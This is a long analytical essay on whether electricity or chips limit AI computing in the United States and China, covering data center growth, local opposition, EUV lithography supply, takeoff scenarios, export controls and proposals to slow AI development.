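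Chips and power can be scarce at the same time. One company may have chips in storage while it waits for a transformer, and another may have an empty building with power but not enough chips. More power would increase the country's total computing only if waiting for power were more common than waiting for chips. Evidence from SemiAnalysis suggests this wasn't the case in early 2026, and evidence from Morgan Stanley suggests it may be by 2027 or 2028.

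### The largest sites keep growing

If a lack of power were stopping American AI companies, it should show first at the largest sites, which need the most electricity in one place. But Epoch AI found that the record for the power of computing equipment at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year. It also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. Computing capacity per unit of power has therefore risen about 40% a year, which matches the improvement in the chips' energy efficiency.

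Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site in November 2026 is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW, though it does more computing than New Carlisle, and Abilene has 824 MW. About a fifth of these estimates are probably off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order could be wrong.

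Abilene is a good test because its developers set a clear target of 1.2 GW around mid-2026. In April the site had about 0.3 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The 824 MW of computing equipment in November implies a total of about 1.0 to 1.15 GW, including cooling and other overhead. The site therefore seems to be a few months late, which is the sort of delay Epoch AI predicted.

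Growth in the size of the largest site may slow. If the ten-month doubling continued, the largest site would have about 3.6 GW of computing equipment by spring 2028, but the largest planned site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have only about 2.3 GW by then. A bigger one could still appear, because Epoch AI lists only projects that have started construction, and its *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years. Companies can also train a single model across several sites. Epoch AI has worked out how a 10 GW training run might use a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

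### Local opposition and electricity bills

Companies that can afford expensive generators can't always get permission to build data centers. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reported. In a national survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area, as did 70% of those under 30. Democrats won both houses of Congress the same night as the ballot measures, but states, counties and utility regulators make most decisions about zoning and electricity bills.

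Voters have some reason to worry about their bills. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would add 6 to 10% to the bill if suppliers passed all of it on. The researchers also found that data centers on four grids paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

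AI companies could afford the remaining $5.1 billion. It is less than 1% of the $600 billion that Dylan Patel said Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026. Paying it might soften opposition over bills, but not opposition over noise, water, farmland or AI itself.

Oracle's planned site in New Mexico shows how permits can hold up a company with plenty of money. The original design had two groups of on-site gas turbines, each limited to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level that would trigger stricter rules. State officials found that one group could emit up to 521 tons and the other 388. They received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing.

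In April 2026 Oracle switched to much cleaner fuel cells, but these still needed a new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis now expects the site to get its first power in 2029 instead of 2027. Oracle says it is keeping to its schedule.

State restrictions have had less effect so far. By June, 14 state legislatures were considering some kind of pause on data centers, according to 龙's *摩根士丹利：电力短缺正成为AI的核心瓶颈*. Maine came closest to a statewide ban, but its governor vetoed the bill in April, and developers had planned less than 5 MW there anyway. Four Indiana counties that imposed pauses had no data centers. SemiAnalysis concluded from cases like these that opposition mostly stops projects that were unlikely to open soon.

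That conclusion predates the November votes, and opposition could spread to Virginia and Texas, which CSIS projected would have about a third of American data center capacity in 2030. Leaders there have mainly tried to protect other customers from higher costs. Virginia's governor joined others in pressing PJM to do so, and the governor of Texas gave regulators a similar instruction. AI companies can accept higher charges much more easily than a ban. Developers are also still proposing many large sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for sites above 100 MW in the first half of the year, which is historically high.

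The supply of skilled workers is another limit. Morgan Stanley expects the United States to be short of about 300,000 electricians over the next decade. According to 李, CSIS estimates that the existing workforce can install only 10 to 20 GW of gas plants a year. Bryant reported that some electricians now earn $750,000. Such pay may attract recruits, but training them takes time. Building sections of data centers in factories could reduce the number of workers needed on site. Dylan Patel expects many of these sections to come from Asia, including China.

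### Building in the Gulf and elsewhere

American companies can also put their chips in other countries. The United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States in 2025 to host a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually reach 5 GW, with OpenAI among the first users. Gulf states have cheap gas, plenty of sun, money to invest in AI companies, and governments that can approve large projects quickly.

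The 2026 war in Iran made the risks to AI construction more obvious. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which most Gulf oil and gas exports pass, probably wouldn't derail the construction of AI data centers, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A site in Abu Dhabi is also within range of Iranian missiles.

Even in peacetime, the host government controls the site's land and electricity, and could use that control as leverage in a dispute with Washington. The American government also has to license the chips and trust that nobody diverts them or breaks its rules by letting Chinese companies use them.

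Other countries are less risky, but building there is not always faster. Dylan Patel said data centers are growing quickly in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. Europe is politically safer than the Gulf but slow to approve projects. Morgan Stanley has lowered its forecast of America's share of world computing from 60% to 55%. If the world total stayed the same, the United States would have about 8% less computing than under the earlier forecast. American companies would still own much of the computing that moved abroad, so they would lose less than the country would.

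### How much computing the United States has lost

A rough estimate for 2026 can start from Dylan Patel's 20 GW:

> computing lost = capacity due × share late × average delay in years × share of delay caused by power

The United States began the year with about 15 GW of AI computing equipment, calculated by taking 70% of the world's 30 GW and subtracting overhead. Adding 20 GW evenly over the year gives an average of 25 GW. The low case uses the largest change in SemiAnalysis's forecasts, the middle case uses Sightline's figure for delays in 2025, and the high case uses Sightline's warning for 2026. The lengths of the delays and the shares of them caused by power are guesses.

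| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new capacity that is late | 5% | 26% | 50% |
| Average delay | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Share of delay caused by power | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average capacity lost in 2026 | 0.1 GW | 1.3 GW | 5 GW |
| Share of American AI computing | under 1% | 5% | 20% |

The true figure is probably between the low and middle cases. Sightline's data include many projects that were unlikely to open on time even with enough power. Companies can also send chips meant for a late site to another one, in which case the country loses little computing. TSMC's factories were full, so extra electricity could not have led to many more chips in 2026.

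Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many chips are in storage. The companies have nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in use, according to 卜, but that total probably includes unfinished buildings as well as idle chips. A loss well above 5% is therefore possible, though it would be hard to reconcile with the growth of the largest sites.

The next two years look riskier. If Morgan Stanley's forecasts for chips and power are both right, American AI capacity at the end of 2028 will be more than a quarter smaller than the chip supply would allow.

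## Power and chips if AI progress accelerates sharply

Most forecasts for the end of the decade extend present trends. In a takeoff, AI would speed up its own improvement, and demand for computing could rise much faster than forecast. Whether a takeoff would favor the country with more power or the one with more chips depends on what speeds up. Researchers at Forethought, an Oxford group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguish feedback loops in AI software, chip technology, chip production and industry as a whole. Three forms of takeoff matter for electricity: better software on existing chips, faster chip production, and rapid growth of all industry through AI and robots.

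### Better software on existing chips

In a software takeoff, AI systems do the work of AI researchers and find ways to get more from the same chips. If a new method halves the computing a model needs, its developer can run twice as many copies, and those copies find the next method sooner. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) describes this loop with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, but if it is below 1, ideas get harder to find too quickly and progress slows unless someone adds chips.

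Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that a software takeoff would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Few power plants could go from order to operation within that year, even in China. Electricity would matter mainly for keeping existing chips running, which would favor the United States because it has about seven times as much installed computing power as China.

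A company could also move chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI found in 2025 that AI's power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. With that split, a developer that stopped serving customers would have 50% more computing power for training and experiments, without any new chips.

The best-known scenario of sharply accelerating AI progress is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing, gathers its chips beside the Tianwan nuclear plant and steals an American model. China has plenty of power at the site but too few chips to catch up.

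Critics of such scenarios reply that AI researchers would run out of computing for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra research labor can replace computing. They found that it can in one version of their model, but not in another that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. If the second version is right, a software-driven acceleration would soon stall for lack of chips. The United States would still have the advantage at first, but China would have more time to build.

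In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin doubts that the race has a finish line. He argues that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while export controls tightened. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel expects the gap to widen again because American companies increasingly sell finished work without showing the model's reasoning, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to train on American output. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have about 10 GW each by the end of 2027, which is probably more than all of China's AI chips use now. A short gap would matter more in a takeoff. If one year brought three years' worth of progress, a two-month delay would leave China as far behind as a six-month delay does at today's pace.

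### Faster chip production

In the second form, AI improves chip designs and helps factories make more chips, which then run more AI. Power matters most in this form because every added chip needs electricity.

The feedback loop in chip production is slower than the one in software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the doubling time of AI chip production at about a year. Speeding that up would be hard, since a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data center can be built in less than a year.

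AI would earn enough to pay for new power supply. In 80,000 Hours' example, a chip that costs $2 an hour to run does the work of an office worker and earns $20 or even $200. With earnings like that, each country would be limited by how much power it could physically add. The United States and its allies would gain first, because they control the most advanced chip production. China would gain only if its own chipmakers could expand at a similar pace.

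### Rapid growth of all industry

The third form begins when AI can do most human work, using robots for physical tasks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculated how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry owns.

Today a company that builds a second factory has to find workers for it. If factories could build robots to do that work, they could put most of their output into more factories, power plants and robots. The growth rate would then depend on how long the whole set of machines takes to produce a copy of itself. Binder found that output could double roughly every year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its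 output, the doubling time would be 20 months.

Electricity would grow more slowly at first, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Binder expects generation to double in about four years and again in another two. If both countries doubled their 2025 output at that initial pace, the United States would add an average of about 130 GW a year and China 300 GW. Binder's transition model uses American data, so applying the same pace to China is an assumption.

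China would start this race ahead, with 2.3 times as much generation and far more manufacturing. A 2.3-fold lead equals 1.2 doublings, so a simple formula gives the head start the United States would need to draw level:

> head start = log₂(2.3) × doubling time = 1.2 × doubling time

If generation doubled every two years, the United States would have to start about two and a half years earlier. An American lead of a few months in AI would not be enough unless it also made American industry grow faster.

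In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to powerful AI but win the industrial race. They expect AI to direct human workers before machines can build copies of themselves. China looks strong in that early phase because it has the larger industrial workforce. It also accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, by Graylin's figures.

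Binder's result is an upper limit on speed under the conditions he states. One objection, made in a forum post that shared Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), is that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect organizations and laws to change slowly enough that AI takes decades to transform the economy. Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the explosion but not stop it. A ten-year delay would still matter a great deal to China and the United States, which are competing over the next five years.

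### How long each country's power would last

A simple model shows when a takeoff that needs more chips would run into a shortage of power. The United States will probably have about 40 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2026, and China about 8 GW. The US estimate roughly doubles the 20 GW from a year earlier, in line with the recent trend. The Chinese estimate adds the 3 to 5 GW of chips China made in 2026 to the approximately 4.4 GW it already had.

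These starting points are uncertain. In August 2025, *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, estimated American AI capacity at only 5 GW and projected that it could pass 50 GW by 2030. Capacity could now pass 50 GW in 2027. Part of the difference arises because the higher figures are calculated as if every chip sold were running at full power.

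The power needed for each year's growth is:

> added need = power at the start of the year × (2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months) − 1)

With a 12-month doubling time, the United States would need another 40 GW in 2027 and 80 GW in 2028.

The low supply figure for the United States is 21 GW a year, Morgan Stanley's forecast through 2028. The high figure is 50 GW, which adds about 30 GW a year from data centers that cut their power use at peak times. For China, the low figure of 30 GW is half of what the power plants built in 2025 left for data centers, because the government now plans to build at roughly half the 2025 pace. The high figure of 100 GW is roughly the firm capacity China added in 2025, including batteries, minus the growth in peak load. Idle coal plants would have to supply much of the energy.

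The table gives the first year in which the added need exceeds each supply figure.

| AI power doubles every | US, 21 GW a year | US, 50 GW a year | China, 30 GW a year | China, 100 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 6 months | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| 3 months | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

China could meet AI's growing power needs for two or three years longer than the United States if those needs doubled every year, but would have no such advantage if they doubled every three months. In that fastest case, AI in the United States would need 600 GW in 2027, more than the country's average generation of 516 GW for all uses in 2025. Neither country's current industry can build nearly that fast, so such rapid AI progress would have to come from software.

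Much of China's extra time comes from starting with less AI data center capacity. If China also had 40 GW, demand that doubled every 12 months would exceed its low supply figure in 2027, the same year as in the United States, and its high figure in 2029, one year later than there. China's power system is larger, but exponential growth would quickly use up the difference.

More efficient chips would change these projections more than anything either country is likely to do about power plants. The table assumes that AI's *power use* doubles every year. If *computing* doubles every year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, power use grows by only 43% a year. The United States would then need 17 GW in 2027 and not reach the high figure of 50 GW until 2030.

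### How many chips the world can make

The model so far assumes an unlimited supply of chips. Dylan Patel expects the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns, to be the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each one costs $300–400 million and contains mirrors that very few people know how to make.

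Patel calculated how many extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines it takes to supply 1 GW of Nvidia's Rubin chips in a year. The chips need about 55,000 of the most advanced silicon wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes about 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million passes.

> passes per machine = 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% running time = about 590,000 a year
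>
> machines per GW = 2 million ÷ 590,000 = about 3.5
>
> limit in 2030 = 700 machines ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year

The 700 machines consist of 250 to 300 already in use in early 2026 and all those ASML would sell through 2030. The 200 GW limit assumes that the machines make only AI chips, and none for phones, laptops or other products. It counts only computing equipment, so the data centers would need 20 to 30% more power.

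ASML has since raised its plans. In July, ASML (2026) expected capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was considering another 30% in 2028. That would bring output to about 110 machines a year in 2028, while Patel expected roughly 100 in 2030. If output then stayed level, the world would have 730 to 780 machines in 2030, enough to make about 210 to 220 GW of chips a year. This limit on chip production rises slowly because most of the machines in use in any year were made in earlier years.

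By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected even the planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). In May he had promised that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", as van Gerven (2026) reported in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. Patel's limit could still be too low, because he left out improvements in how many wafers each machine can process.

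AI chip output can grow faster than the number of machines until AI chips use all the capacity that now goes to other products. At Patel's ratio, the roughly 30 GW of computing equipment that companies are installing worldwide in 2026 would occupy about 100 machines, less than a third of the total.

### Chips against power

The next table shows how much power each year's new chips would need. The American rows assume that world additions grow at a steady rate from 30 GW in 2026, that 70% of them go to the United States, and that overhead adds a quarter to the power they need. The Chinese rows start from 4 GW in 2026. The supply of EUV machines doesn't limit China's output, because export controls already keep it from buying any.

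| Power for new chips (GW) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Power the country could add each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, AI gets all EUV capacity by 2030 | 42 | 68 | 109 | 175 | 21–50 |
| US, AI gets half | 36 | 48 | 65 | 88 | 21–50 |
| China, chip output doubles yearly | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 30–100 |
| China, chip output grows 60% a year | 6 | 10 | 16 | 26 | 30–100 |

In the United States, power runs short before chips do, in 2027 with the low figure for power supply and in 2028 or 2029 with the high one. In China, chips remain the limit in nearly every case. Power becomes the limit only if chip output doubles every year and the power supply stays at the low figure, and then not until 2029.

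Patel would call the American supply figures too low. He thinks batteries and rarely used power plants could free 20% of a one-terawatt grid, or 200 GW, for data centers, and that on-site engines, turbines and fuel cells could add hundreds of gigawatts more. If he is right on both counts, the United States could supply the 394 GW that the new chips in the first row need over four years. But American demand peaked at about 759 GW in the summer of 2025, and 20% of that is only about 150 GW. The Duke University researchers found room for 76 to 126 GW.

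Patel himself calls labor a "humongous constraint". The 1.2 GW site in Abilene had about 5,000 workers. At that ratio, building 175 GW in a year would take about 730,000 workers. That is close to the number of electricians in the United States, though many of the workers would have other trades. Prefabricated sections would reduce the number of workers needed.

### One training run across many sites

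A takeoff might also require a few very large training runs, which would be harder to power than the same chips spread across the country. OpenAI's training run for GPT-4 drew 22 MW around the start of 2023, and the largest run in 2025 drew about 150 MW. EPRI and Epoch AI expect the largest run in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

The forecast divides the growth in computing by the two things that hold power down, more efficient hardware and longer runs. With values from the middle of the white paper's ranges:

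> growth in power = 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.6 times a year

Training runs already last more than 100 days. A developer that trains for much longer risks finishing with an outdated model, so EPRI expects durations to grow by only 10 to 20% a year. The forecast of power demand doesn't cover whether anyone could supply that much, and Epoch AI warns that the upper end may not be feasible by 2030.

A single site doesn't have to supply all the power for a training run. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange the changes each copy calculated, average them and continue from the same updated model. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange sends about 2 terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits a second. That delay is tolerable if each training step takes 20 seconds. Sites can also exchange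 updates less often, though this may make the model worse.

EPRI reports that developers have synchronized training between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. A 16 GW training run could therefore use seven sites, each as large as the largest site Epoch AI expects by spring 2028. This weakens one of China's possible advantages, the ability to deliver 10 GW or more of power to a single site.

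With chips that use 2.5 times as much electricity for the same work, China would need 10 GW to match an American run of 4 GW, and 40 GW to match one of 16 GW. If Chinese chip output grows by 60% a year, the country will have about 67 GW of AI chips at the end of 2030, so the 40 GW run would use 60% of them.

### When China's power could decide the outcome

China's power advantage would decide the outcome only if Chinese chip output doubled every year through 2030, American developers continued to add about 21 GW of power a year, and the takeoff lasted long enough for the difference to accumulate.

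If the first two conditions hold, China would add computing capacity faster than the United States in 2030. At present efficiencies, an H100-equivalent needs about 1 kW in the United States and 2.5 kW in China, so China's 64 GW would power 26 million new H100-equivalents that year, compared with 21 million in the United States. Over the whole period from 2027 to 2030, however, the United States would add 84 million and China 48 million. Including the chips each country already has, China's total would not overtake that of the United States until about 2034, even if China added 100 GW a year after 2030.

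If American developers managed 50 GW a year instead, the United States would add about twice as much computing as China in 2030. Power would still limit American AI but wouldn't put China ahead. American companies could also put some of their chips abroad.

The condition on Chinese chips is the hardest to meet. All of China's advanced chip factories rely on ASML's older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Patel expects China to build DUV machines entirely on its own by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number a wild guess. He also expects it to have working extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines by then, but not to make many. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production. China would also have to solve its memory shortage.

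A long takeoff would give China time to do all this. In an interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel summarized the idea as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins". Dylan Patel agreed, but added that even without human-level AI within a few years, the United States would pull further ahead if AI revenue keeps growing fast enough to pay for more data centers. If the returns are disappointing, American investment could fall while China goes on building a complete chip industry.

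### What this means for export controls

If software advances sharply accelerated AI progress, the chip export controls that mattered would be those already in place. Chips take months to ship and install, so banning or allowing sales partway through would change little. Protecting models from theft would matter more, because a rival that stole a model could skip the research that produced it.

The case for controls is strongest if progress depends on chip production, because China could power imported chips almost at once.

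An American power shortage makes it harder to decide whether to sell chips to China. If American developers can't power all the chips Nvidia makes, selling the rest to China wouldn't reduce American computing, and Nvidia would have a good commercial argument for selling them. But the sales would still shrink the American lead, because China would get chips that would otherwise have sat in a warehouse or gone to an allied country. Policymakers who care about the lead should therefore become less willing to sell as American power gets scarcer.

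Over a decade, export controls could work against their purpose. Graylin argues that they reduce American leverage and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. He would limit them to clear military and security threats, though he concedes that some controls may gain time in a conflict. China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the broad controls of 2022, so it's unclear how much of its progress the controls caused.

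Controls on chipmaking machines remain more effective than controls on chips if the takeoff is long, because they affect how fast Chinese chip output can double. These controls are weakest on deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. ASML expects capacity to build about 130 immersion machines, the more advanced type of DUV machine, in 2026, and 30% more in 2027. China's chipmakers could expand faster if they got some of these machines.

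### What this means for proposals to slow AI down

Limits on new data centers would do little to slow a software takeoff, which can run on chips that companies already have. A proposal aimed at that danger has to restrict how developers use their chips, for example by limiting how much computing they give to automated AI research. Outsiders couldn't check compliance from satellite images, which show a data center's cooling units but not what its computers are calculating.

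If progress depends on new chips, a slowdown is easier to verify, and the United States could try one alone for a while before China caught up. If American companies stopped adding chips altogether, China would erase a sevenfold lead in just under three years by doubling its computing annually, or in about four by increasing it 60% a year. A partial slowdown could last longer. These estimates ignore improvements in software, which could shorten the time if Chinese researchers made them faster than American researchers did.

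An agreement between the two countries could limit power, computing, or the size of each data center. Power is the easiest to measure from outside, but equal limits on it would allow the United States about 2.5 times as much computing as China, which China would be unlikely to accept. A limit on computing would be fairer but would require inspectors to count chips. A cap on the size of each data center would fail because developers can train one model across many sites.

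Governments could also try to slow chip production by restricting sales of EUV machines, which only ASML supplies. This would take effect gradually. If ASML stopped selling the machines at the end of 2026, the roughly 340 in place could still make chips for almost 100 GW of computing equipment a year, three times what companies are installing now. The restriction would not affect China's factories, which don't use EUV machines.

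Restraint would be hardest to maintain in an industrial takeoff. Binder argues that a country that held back while its rival went ahead would soon have a much smaller industrial base, because a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Even if the United States and China both stopped, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems.

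Graylin thinks cooperation is more realistic than this suggests, because each country can repeatedly watch what the other does and respond. He wants direct talks on AI safety and notes that neither country's national AI plan of July 2025 mentioned the other. Talks held while advanced chips still come from a few factories would have the best chance of producing an enforceable limit, because inspectors will have far more to check once machines can build more factories in any country with minerals and sunlight.
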